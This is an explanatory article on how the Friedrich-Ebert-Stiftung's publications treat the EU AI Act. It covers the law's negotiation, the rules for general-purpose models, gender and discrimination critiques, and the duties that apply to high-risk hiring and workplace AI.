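# The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung on the EU AI Act

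## The foundation, the AI Act and the negotiations of 2021 to 2024

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) is a German political foundation close to the Social Democratic Party (SPD). It was founded in 1925 and is named after Friedrich Ebert, Germany's first democratically elected president. Each of Germany's larger parties has an associated foundation, legally separate from the party and financed largely with public money, which does political education, awards scholarships and works abroad. On its *About us* page, the FES declares itself aligned with Social Democracy and the free trade unions, and describes its work as independent. It is active in more than 100 countries.

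The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) has published texts and held events on the EU's general law on AI, the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), since 2021. Much of this work comes from its Competence Centre on the Future of Work (FES Future of Work), which it founded in Brussels in 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the law. The centre runs projects on collective agreements about AI, workers' data rights, platform work, and AI and gender equality. It often works with UNI Europa, the European federation of service-sector unions. FES authors therefore tend to focus on how the AI Act affects the workplace, and they write more about hiring software than about the models behind ChatGPT.

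The texts differ in how closely they reflect the foundation's own position. Some are signed analyses, such as Karagianni (2025), *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act through a gender lens*, a twelve-page paper published by the foundation. Others are short signed articles on the centre's blog or signed commentary in the *IPS Journal*, FES's online magazine on international politics. Most FES publications carry a notice that the views are the author's, which matters because the authors disagree. In *We need more collective bargaining on artificial intelligence in the workplace*, Philipp, a policy officer at FES, calls the Act groundbreaking but finds that it lacks specific protections at work. In *Protecting Workers’ Rights in Digitalised Workplaces*, Colclough, who runs an outside consultancy called the Why Not Lab, agrees with the organisations that think the adopted law protects fundamental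 rights too weakly. Both articles appeared on the same blog, which FES presents as a place for different views, and neither is an official position. Guests at events also speak for themselves. Unsigned explainers and project pages come closer to an official position.

FES's Shanghai office and the Intellisia Institute in Guangzhou wrote a longer paper, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), after four workshops with Chinese and German experts. In the foreword, they present its positions as the essence of those discussions. The paper is therefore institutional, but it records what a mixed group could agree on.

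### How the Act works

The European Commission's question-and-answer document *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) gives the Act's purpose as reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act does this mainly by sorting AI systems according to what people use them for.

The AI Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified disadvantage) and emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It allows high-risk systems under conditions. A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of a regulated product or serves a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. The provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment,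 which shows before sale that the system meets the requirements. The deployer, who uses the system, has fewer duties, though some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the transparency rules, people should know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The Act sets no specific obligations for other systems.

Most of the Act deals with the high-risk class, which was meant to cover only a minority of AI applications. According to Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of applications would fall into this class, a figure it cited in response to the complaint that it was overregulating a young market. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *What to take away from the European law on artificial intelligence* accordingly describes the Act as a targeted intervention, unlike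 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies across all sectors.

In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) call the resulting Act a hybrid. Most provisions follow the tradition of product safety law and rest on the EU's power to harmonise the single market. Others, especially the bans, extend into non-discrimination, data protection and criminal procedure. Civil society groups and some academics had wanted more provisions of this second kind from the start.

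FES authors describe this structure mostly correctly, with some errors. Philipp counts three risk categories, which is right if one leaves out the systems without obligations. He also calls the Act a directive, but it is a regulation. The difference matters to his readers because a regulation applies to employers directly, while a directive binds them only once each member state has turned it into national law. The table of risks in the Shanghai paper gives four levels and a maximum fine of 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. The 6 per cent comes from the Commission's proposal; the adopted Act sets the maximum for a large company at 7 per cent or 35 million euros, whichever is higher.

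### From the proposal to the law

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, but FES did not take it up at once. In December its Brussels centre held an online debate on algorithms in the job market. In the invitation to the debate, *Tech-Talk on AI and the EU Labour Market* (2021), the organisers asked whether the GDPR fully protects job seekers from algorithmic matching but did not mention the AI proposal.

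In November 2022, FES and the Charlemagne Society brought trade unionists, Commission officials, researchers and an IBM representative to Aachen for a conference that took the proposal as its starting point. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, gave a keynote. He was one of the European Parliament's two rapporteurs for the Act, the members who steer a bill through. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *European Charlemagne Labour Forum 2022* (2022), the organisers' report on the event, names transparency and codetermination as the keys to trustworthy AI. Codetermination means giving employees' representatives a share in company decisions, a practice that is strong in Germany. The Commission's draft said a good deal about transparency but did not address codetermination.

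OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the conference. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* explains that Parliament's vote allowed the trilogue to begin, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text.

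The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) commented on this stage on the page for its *AI* project, a series of panel discussions, film screenings and lectures with its country offices, including those in Budapest and Lisbon. FES says there that Parliament passed the legislation on 14 June 2023. On that date, Parliament had only adopted its negotiating position, and FES itself mentions the start of negotiations in the same sentence. The foundation gives common rules across the member states and a clearer definition of AI as the two main reasons for the Act. It is right about common rules, but a clearer definition is a means to them, and the foundation leaves out fundamental rights, which the Commission lists among its aims.

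The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's page highlights three of Parliament's amendments: a revised definition of AI systems, a longer list of prohibited systems, and obligations for general-purpose and generative AI such as ChatGPT. The adopted law included all three, with changes.

The Commission had defined AI through a list of programming techniques. The adopted Act instead covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public spaces completely, but the final text lets the police use it in defined cases. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI Kompakt AI Act* (2024), a briefing by a German expert network, lists the gaps in this ban among the Act's weaknesses. The third amendment nearly made the negotiations fail.

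The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a session of some 36 hours. Ambassadors of the member states approved the compromise text on 2 February 2024. Their approval ended fears that Germany, France and Italy might still stop it, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Gstrein and colleagues report that Parliament voted for the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, that the Council followed on 21 May, and that the text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. The Act entered into force in August. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, while the adopted text set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application.

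The Shanghai paper is a poor guide to this sequence. Its cover date is March 2023, but it describes later events. The trilogue followed the June vote and produced a deal in December, whereas the paper says that Parliament held three readings in 2023 and that the trilogue began in December.

### The "Buzzwords" explainer

The fullest unsigned FES statement on the Act as a whole is a short explainer on the website of its Romanian office. FES published it in 2024, around the European elections, as part of a series called "Buzzwords in European Affairs". The series aims to explain common terms and report what Social Democrats think about them. The explainer mixes the two, so it is not always clear whether a sentence reports a party view or states the foundation's own.

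The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung describes AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, a definition that is looser than the Act's and does not draw on it. The foundation argues that AI needs comprehensive regulation because people can misuse it and because it can cause unintended harm. The Act sets the first standards, so the foundation considers it a starting point. It argues that further laws will have to follow, since AI will change economies and labour markets far more than it has so far.

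According to the explainer, Social Democrats do not oppose the technology but want it to benefit people rather than the profits of large technology companies. FES therefore makes three demands. Every new technology must be assessed for discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights. Any technology that poses a substantial risk to those rights "has to be banned". Nobody may use technology to exploit workers or keep them under surveillance. FES considers the Act a significant achievement for the Social Democrats (S&D) in the European Parliament because it contains the first safeguards against such outcomes, but believes the group must now press for more.

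The demand for a ban is stricter than the Act and anything the negotiators considered. In the Act, a serious risk to fundamental rights is the usual reason for classing a system as high-risk, and high-risk systems may go on the market once the provider has met the requirements. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, can discriminate against thousands of people at a time. The explainer's rule, read literally, would make it illegal, while the Act allows it with documentation, tested data and human oversight. The first demand also goes beyond the Act, which requires no general assessment of every new technology. By the Commission's estimate, at least 85 per cent of applications would stay outside the high-risk class.

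The rule can be read more mildly. If "substantial risk" means the risk that remains after all safeguards, the rule comes close to the Act, which obliges providers to reduce risks until the remainder is acceptable. But the explainer does not mention safeguards at this point, or the high-risk class, and a reader who knew the Act only from this text would think it works by banning systems. The foundation's other texts do not support the literal reading. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung paper from Shanghai praises the graded approach for avoiding both overregulation and gaps, and asks that high-risk systems be subject to mandatory duties that accredited independent bodies can verify. This demand for stronger conditions would make a practical difference, because the Act lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most Annex III uses, including recruitment.

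FES recommends three texts for further reading, all from the weeks around the trilogue deal. One is a statement by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decisions, and its title refers to a dangerous loophole. Another is a report on algorithms at work by the Foundation for European Progressive Studies and Nordic partners. The third is Veronica Nilsson's "Avoiding an AI dystopia for workers", which the *IPS Journal* published on 19 December 2023, eleven days after the deal.

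### General-purpose models

Sorting AI into risk levels by use works badly for a model without a fixed use. Gstrein and colleagues explain that older machine-learning systems needed a new model and a new set of labelled examples for each task, and performed poorly on data from new sources. A system that detected brain tumours well on scans from one medical centre did markedly worse on scans from another. Foundation models learn from very large and varied data, and developers can adapt one model to many tasks. The same model may end up in a chatbot, a hiring tool and a medical product, which belong to different risk levels.

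The 2021 proposal did not deal precisely with foundation models. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, sees this gap as the origin of a dispute that could have derailed the agreement up to the end. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Council under its French presidency drafted certain duties for general-purpose AI that might serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency wanted such AI to meet all the high-risk requirements. Parliament went furthest in June 2023, with a new Article 28b that put duties on foundation models whatever the risk of the final use.

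In the trilogue, the Spanish presidency and Parliament worked on a graduated scheme with stricter rules for the most powerful models. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) report initial progress in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*. The talks stalled on 10 November 2023. Germany, France and Italy refused binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. This was also the Act's original logic. Germany and France also had companies to protect, Aleph Alpha and Mistral respectively.

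Jascha Bareis made the case against them in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), an opinion piece published on Verfassungsblog in the last days of the talks. Bareis argues that a fault in a foundation model, such as a bias or a security gap, spreads into every product built on it. If the law does not regulate the model, the costs of compliance and liability fall on thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that adapt it and cannot inspect it. Bareis also blames lobbying by large technology companies. The piece gives stronger evidence that these companies had money and access than that they changed the three governments' minds, but the argument about costs holds either way.

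The compromise has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft and intrusion. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate further models. Codes of practice remain as a way for providers to show compliance, but the duties themselves are binding. Parliament thus secured binding rules, while the sceptical governments limited the heavier duties to a small group of models. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* treats the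 step from "high" to "systemic" risk as a possible departure from the original design, and the benchmarks for the upper tier as uncertain.

This dispute complicates the explainer's claim of a Social Democratic achievement, because the German government that resisted binding rules had a Social Democratic chancellor, Olaf Scholz. FES credits the Social Democrats in Parliament, however, and that claim is fair but incomplete. Benifei led the negotiations together with a liberal colleague, and the final majority reached far beyond the Social Democrats' group. Benifei later gave some of the credit to Spain. At an FES panel in Barcelona in 2026, on a recording in Global Progressive Mobilisation's *The Future of Work in the Age of Generative AI*, he said Parliament had been lucky to negotiate with Pedro Sánchez's Socialist government, and added that he was not flattering his hosts. Gstrein and colleagues,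 however, list Spain among the states that challenged Parliament's more rights-centred text.

FES published little on the dispute and hardly anything on the two tiers. The one relevant proposal in its Shanghai paper is to keep AI open-source as far as possible, so that disruptive tools do not emerge suddenly behind closed doors. The Act goes a small way towards this by exempting open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. FES is more critical in an unsigned passage on its *Workers' Data Rights* page, written as ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion were arriving. It calls the EU's new digital laws, including the AI Act, vital but defensive, and asks whether Europe will once more accept a finished technology and "belatedly" manage some of its risks. More bans would not answer this complaint, which, unlike the one in "Buzzwords", concerns who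 develops AI and for what purpose.

The foundation's events on generative AI have followed this second line. Benifei opened a conference on creative work, where Ellen Stutzman of the Writers Guild of America described how Hollywood's writers had won limits on the use of AI, and a second panel discussed copyright and data protection. FES and Open Future, a digital policy think tank, held a debate on how to keep AI companies from capturing the value of journalism, research and art, and on what tools might be needed beyond copyright law and existing EU rules. Neither programme focused on systemic risk. In the autumn of 2026 the foundation announced a discussion of European technological sovereignty and the geopolitics of AI on its *News and Events* page.

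The Barcelona panel linked these concerns to the Act. Its host, from FES Future of Work, said that creative workers now compete with systems built from their own work, taken without consent or pay, and that a few mostly American firms dominate the sector. He described the policy response as limited, and said the AI Act sets a few conditions and was already under attack. He was referring to the European Commission's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025), a November 2025 proposal to amend the Act and simplify its application. Benifei, also a rapporteur for that revision, expected the workplace rules to survive intact and was more worried about the transparency provisions for generative AI.

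## Fundamental rights and discrimination

The revision of the Act that Benifei was negotiating became law in July 2026. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament and Council postponed the duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III, including hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FES authors who write about discrimination mostly write about these duties. Nobody has yet had to follow them, so the authors' criticism is easier to check against the text of the law than against experience.

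Karagianni makes the most detailed criticism. She argues that the Act deals with discrimination in such general terms that it may miss women who face several disadvantages at once, such as women of colour. She counts how often the Act uses certain terms and comments on five of its articles. Her cases come from earlier literature: Amazon's recruitment tool, an Italian ruling against the delivery platform Deliveroo, lie detection in an EU border pilot, and VioGén, the Spanish interior ministry's system for assessing the risk of gender-based violence.

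### Gender in the text of the Act

The words "discrimination" and "non-discrimination" appear in more than a dozen places in the AI Act. "Gender equality" appears three times, and "women" only in two recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law without creating duties. "Transgender", "intersex" and "non-binary" do not appear. Karagianni concludes that gender-neutral wording can hide the problems of particular groups and asks for explicit terms.

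A word count is weak evidence of whom a law protects, because a duty to look for unlawful discrimination covers sex discrimination whether or not it mentions women. The count is more useful as a guide to legal force, and on that point Karagianni understates her case. Two of the three mentions of gender equality are in recitals. She reads the third, Article 95(2)(e), as requiring the member states and the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to assess and reduce harm to vulnerable groups. But the article concerns voluntary codes, as the heading in Springlex's *Article 95 Codes of conduct for voluntary application of specific requirements* shows. Such codes may address gender equality but don't have to, so the only provision in the Act's articles that mentions it is optional.

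Her explanation of the gap is doubtful. She writes that Poland's opposition kept the term out of earlier drafts, but the article she cites dates from 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the Act.

Karagianni is right that the ban in Article 5 omits gender. The article bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to infer someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The EU's data protection authorities recommended in 2021 that legislators include gender as well. Without it, software that sorts faces into male and female may go on the market, but it is still regulated, since Annex III classes biometric categorisation by protected characteristics as high-risk. Karagianni also describes the ban as applying in public spaces, but that limit belongs to the separate rule on live facial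 recognition by the police.

Legislators have since extended Article 5 to sexualised deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban also applies to anyone who uses a system for that purpose. Karagianni counts sexualised deepfakes made without consent as a form of gender-based violence, and Mosene writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Gender Equality*, a pair of articles on an FES project page, that the victims are almost exclusively women and girls. The recitals justify the ban on similar grounds, describing such material as sexual violence, in particular against women.

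### Standards and conformity assessment

Karagianni reads Article 6 as requiring compliance with harmonised standards. In the adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union, Article 6 only defines which systems are high-risk. The requirements begin at Article 8, and Article 40 covers the standards. This mix-up does not undermine her argument about standards.

The Act sets general requirements, such as that training data be "sufficiently representative", a phrase Mosene finds vague. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn such requirements into technical specifications. A provider that follows a standard listed in the Official Journal has a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Whoever writes the standard therefore has a large say in what "sufficiently representative"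 means. According to Karagianni, powerful companies and governments dominate the process, and most international AI standards have protected the goals of the organisations that use AI. She wants standards to require bias audits and diverse data, and women of colour and other affected groups to help write them. She also warns of tokenism, in which these groups attend but have no influence.

She gives no breakdown of who sits on the committees. Her nearest figure, that women hold 22 per cent of "AI stakeholder positions", comes from an Alan Turing Institute report and does not describe the standards bodies. Her remark that the work was going slowly is better supported, since legislators later named the late standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. She also does not mention that the presumption covers only the AI Act's own requirements, so a company that follows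 every standard can still lose a discrimination case.

The provider then has to complete the conformity assessment under Article 43. Karagianni wants a diverse team to carry it out, with a bias audit that examines gender together with race, class and disability. Examining them separately can miss discrimination against people in a combined group. Suppose 1,000 people apply through a ranking tool: 400 white men, 400 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women. The tool shortlists 180 of the white men, 220 of the white women, 70 of the Black men and 30 of the Black women. An auditor who checks gender and race separately will find no disparity, because the tool shortlists half of the men, half of the women, half of the white applicants and half of the Black applicants. Yet Black women have a 30 per cent chance of being shortlisted, while every other group has at least a 45 per cent chance.

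FES authors disagree about how far the Act deals with bias. Mosene finds no binding requirements on anti-discrimination in it. Olczak, in *Artificial intelligence, fundamental rights and intersectionality*, an article on the FES blog, says it bans AI systems that breach non-discrimination principles. Both claims are too strong. The Act contains no such general ban, but Article 10 obliges providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Article 10 does not prescribe a method or expressly require the combined check.

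The combined check also needs sensitive data. Comparing men with women is legally fairly simple, but the GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. In July 2026 the European Union extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. An employer may therefore run the audit that Karagianni has in mind, though the extension creates no obligation to look for bias.

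Her call for independent oversight bodies addresses a larger gap. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. The first outsider to examine a hiring tool's bias checks may therefore be an authority acting after a complaint.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Two procedures in the Act directly address risks to rights. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, but only those they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Article 27 requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. They must describe how, how long and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm those groups may suffer. They must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including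 how people can complain, and report the result to the supervisory authority.

Karagianni doubts that these procedures will reveal harm to women. Deciding what counts as a risk to non-discrimination takes judgement, which gendered assumptions can shape. She argues that unless the assessments specifically examine gender, they may protect only a standard person who is typically male and often white and able-bodied.

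Her remedy is a gender impact assessment. The assessor would identify effects on women, men, and non-binary, intersex and gender non-conforming people, and ask whether the system reinforces or reduces existing inequalities. The assessor would also examine how gender combines with race, class, ethnicity, disability and age, and consider the rights guaranteed by treaties such as the UN convention on discrimination against women. This would require data broken down by gender, as well as indicators for results such as labour market participation or access to justice. For a hiring tool, the assessor would examine both the ranking and whether more or fewer women end up with jobs.

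Karagianni is less clear about where this assessment belongs. She says that incorporating it into the procedures under Articles 9 and 27 is essential, but warns on the same page that conflating the assessments could produce ineffective repetition and undermine real protection. The two statements are compatible if the gender assessment shares facts with the others but keeps its own questions and result. She points towards this when she suggests combining several focused assessments, but does not specify who would do what.

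The recommendations contain the paper's most serious legal errors. Karagianni asks for rigorous enforcement of gender equality impact assessments "as outlined in Articles 9 and 27(a)", but neither article provides for one, so her proposal would need a new rule or a voluntary practice. She also writes that Article 69(2)(d) requires design teams to include non-binary, intersex and transgender people. In the adopted Act, Article 69 concerns member states' access to a panel of scientific experts. Article 69 of the Commission's proposal dealt with codes of conduct, which are now in Article 95, and diverse teams are a voluntary aim in both versions. She cites Articles 57 and 58 for the involvement of stakeholders in conformity assessments, but they set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under supervision. Parts of the paper seem to rest on an earlier draft, and it refers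 to the Act's entry into force as a future event, though the Act had entered into force five months earlier.

The 2026 revision bears on Karagianni's warning about merged assessments. Deployers may now copy or cross-reference parts of their data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data, wherever those parts already meet a duty under Article 27. This saves work, but an assessment written for data protection may contain little about gender. The AI Office must also develop a template questionnaire for the Article 27 assessment, and it could include Karagianni's questions without any further change to the law.

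### Amazon's recruitment tool

Article 27 leaves out most private employers. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, it applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A ministry that introduced a new system like VioGén would have to assess its effect on rights, but a retailer that introduced a CV-ranking tool would not.

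Amazon's hiring tool is the best-known example of a discriminatory AI system. The company trained it on past applications, most of them from men, and it learned to prefer men. Mosene adds that it marked down female first names and terms such as "women's college". Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned the tool. Deleting names from the applications would not have been enough. Nagell (2025) explains in the FES paper *Gender & AI at Work* that even without data on an applicant's gender, a model can infer it from sports, club memberships or earlier job titles that are more common among men.

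A private employer that used such a tool in the EU in December 2026 would face the following rules.

| Rule | Does it bind the employer? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Equality law | Yes | Already applies |
| GDPR | Yes | Already applies |
| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Yes | Already applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Deployer's duties (Article 26) | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |
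| Risk management, bias checks and conformity assessment | Only if it built the tool itself | From 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | No, unless it provides public services | From 2 December 2027 |

As a deployer, the employer will have to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that the tool is being used. Amazon built its tool for its own use, so the Act would treat Amazon as both provider and deployer. Most employers buy such software and will depend on the seller's bias checks. The seller cannot avoid the high-risk classification by calling the ranking a preparatory task, because the Act always counts an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people.

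The dates leave another gap, because a tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. An employer could therefore use an old ranking tool for years without these duties.

Once the provider's duties apply, they would probably expose a fault like Amazon's. Data drawn mostly from men's applications are hardly representative, and a simple comparison of men's and women's scores would show the bias. The case is therefore good evidence for bias checks but weaker evidence for Karagianni's main criticism, which concerns disadvantages that such a comparison misses.

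### Equality law and the GDPR

Supporters of the Act can reply that it was never meant to protect fundamental rights on its own. EU law has prohibited sex discrimination in hiring since the 1970s, and Nagell, writing about Norwegian law, points out that such a prohibition applies whether a human or an AI system makes the decision. An employer can violate the prohibition without intending to discriminate. If a rejected applicant can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The GDPR also still applies in full alongside the AI Act. It restricts decisions made solely by automated means and requires an impact assessment where processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

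This reply is strong for the Amazon case but weaker for combined discrimination. In *Parris* (2016), a case about a gay man's pension rights that involved age and sexual orientation, the EU's Court of Justice held that two grounds together do not amount to discrimination if neither does alone. On that reasoning, the Black women in the example above could struggle in court, because the tool treats women overall no worse than men and Black applicants overall no worse than white ones. The EU has begun to recognise combined discrimination, as in its 2023 pay transparency directive, but has not adopted a general rule on it. Karagianni's request for a clear legal definition of intersectional discrimination therefore addresses a real gap, though the gap is mainly in equality law.

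Olczak, of the think tank Gender Five Plus, finds similar gaps in two other laws. The GDPR refers to vulnerable people without defining them, and data protection authorities have so far dealt mostly with children. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the largest ones to assess risks such as discrimination, but not to consider how several kinds of discrimination interact. Olczak cites research that social media companies remove marginalised groups' posts too readily while leaving up abuse directed at them. She does not discuss the equality directives, which matter most in hiring.

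Olczak's objection to the AI Act itself is that it exempts AI systems used exclusively for national security. She fears that governments will use the exemption to introduce mass biometric surveillance without an impact assessment. The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption, so police who want to use live facial recognition for ordinary law enforcement still need an impact assessment and the approval of a court or independent authority. In urgent cases, they may request that approval up to 24 hours after they start using the system. But governments have wide discretion over what they call national security, so her concern remains plausible.

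Nagell's paper is about preventing discrimination, whereas equality law mostly works after the harm, when someone complains. The paper came out of a workshop on women's safety, health and equality at work, which FES Future of Work, FES Nordic Countries and the European Trade Union Confederation held in Brussels on 11 June 2025. Nagell recommends a 2023 guide by Norway's equality ombud, which covers five phases: planning, training data, model development, testing, and use under supervision. Under the guide, developers ask early on whom the system will affect and whether past inequality has shaped the data, and they test for direct, indirect and compound discrimination before release. This is close to the audit that Karagianni wants, but it requires access to the system during development. Nagell concedes that organisations too often buy systems ready-made and ask the critical questions late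 or never.

One of Nagell's examples concerns bias that auditing software would not detect. In a study of 1,026 software engineers, people rated identical work as less competent when they believed its author had used AI. Ratings fell by 13 per cent for women and 6 per cent for men. In response, Nagell wants more training for women and cites the Act's requirement that staff have sufficient AI literacy. Legislators have since reduced this to a duty to support learning, without guaranteeing any level of literacy. Training women would in any case do little to stop colleagues judging them more harshly for the same work.

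### The Fundamental Rights Agency's interviews

Karagianni's doubts about the assessments are partly a prediction about how companies and authorities will behave. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), provides some evidence on this. Researchers interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. They conducted 38 interviews, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, and supplemented them with focus groups and interviews with affected people. The fieldwork took place in 2024, as the EU was adopting the Act, according to van der Have's presentation of the study, also titled *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025).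 The study can therefore show how prepared people were but not how well the Act works, and its sample is too small to show how common a practice is.

Many interviewees did not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. FRA (2025) reports in its press release that providers were generally aware of privacy, data protection and non-discrimination but often overlooked other rights. Providers of software that assesses children's reading, for example, often failed to consider the right to education. Many relied on human oversight as a safeguard, although the person in charge may trust the system too much or miss its mistakes.

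These findings support Karagianni's concern that companies lack a reliable way to assess rights, and FRA agrees with her that self-assessment works only with independent oversight. The findings give less support to what she says about discrimination, because providers already recognise it as a risk and FRA is mainly concerned about the rights they overlook. The published findings do not show whether providers look for combined discrimination, which they could miss even if they are aware of discrimination in general.

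FRA also discusses an exemption in Article 6 that Karagianni does not discuss. A provider may declare that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. FRA warns that even file handling can harm people if the results are wrong, and that a broad reading of the exemption would create loopholes. It asks the Commission and national authorities to monitor how providers use the exemption. The risk of loopholes is smaller for tools that rank applicants, which count as profiling, than for software that only sorts or summarises their files.

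FRA wants supervisors to have more money, staff and expertise in fundamental rights. The 2026 revision clarifies how those who enforce equality law can get evidence. They can request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. This could help a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination but cannot see how the software works. It will be of limited use for hiring tools before December 2027, because the Act does not oblige providers to produce most of the documents until then.

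## High-risk AI at work and the protection it gives employees

The AI Act covers employees mainly through point 4 of Annex III, which deals with employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* explains that AI in these areas can affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights. The European Commission's *Employment* page adds that such AI may repeat old patterns of discrimination, and that software that monitors people may undermine their privacy.

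Point 4(a) deals with recruitment and selection: targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) deals with people who already have work. It covers systems intended for decisions on the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal, as well as systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour. People who work through platforms are included even if they are not employees.

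The condition on task allocation excludes some management software. In *The laws and flaws of AI management in the workplace*, an article on the FES blog, Aloisi lists tools now common in offices and factories. Software that ranks call-centre staff by performance falls under point 4(b), as does software that records how long a maintenance worker spends with each client. A program that only suggests the quickest route to the next client probably does not, because it relies on the roads and not on the worker's behaviour.

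### The exemption and the limit for profiling

Besides the narrow procedural and preparatory tasks already mentioned, the European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two other kinds of system that Article 6(3) exempts. The first improves the result of work a human has already completed. The second detects patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. Any exempt system must pose no significant risk of harm.

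This exemption covers little at work, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to analyse or predict their performance at work. A tool that scores employees almost certainly meets that definition. The exemption is still useful for software that converts CVs into a single format or corrects the wording of a job advertisement.

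An employer also cannot avoid the rules by having a manager approve every result. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*). Under the draft, a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The law firm McCann FitzGerald also finds, in its *Employment Spotlight*, that the Commission reads the employment category broadly. One of the Commission's own examples, a job-matching system whose recommendations affect which candidates employers see, cannot use the exemption.

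The 2026 revision left the exemption in Article 6(3) unchanged but made its use harder for outsiders to check. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but it no longer has to publish a summary of those reasons there. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, while a works council that looks up a product can see only which condition the provider relies on.

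### What providers and employers must do

The provider of an employment system must build in automatic logging and write instructions for the employer on what the system can do and where it is likely to fail. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring how the system performs. These duties are in addition to the risk management, data checks, human oversight and conformity assessment described earlier.

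Article 26 sets out the employer's duties, several of which came up in the Amazon example. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers must keep the system's logs for at least six months and, if they control the input data, make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer with reason to believe a system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority.

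Employers must also report serious incidents immediately. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act, includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, not just events such as injuries or power failures. An employer that discovers unlawful sex discrimination in its promotion software would therefore have to report it.

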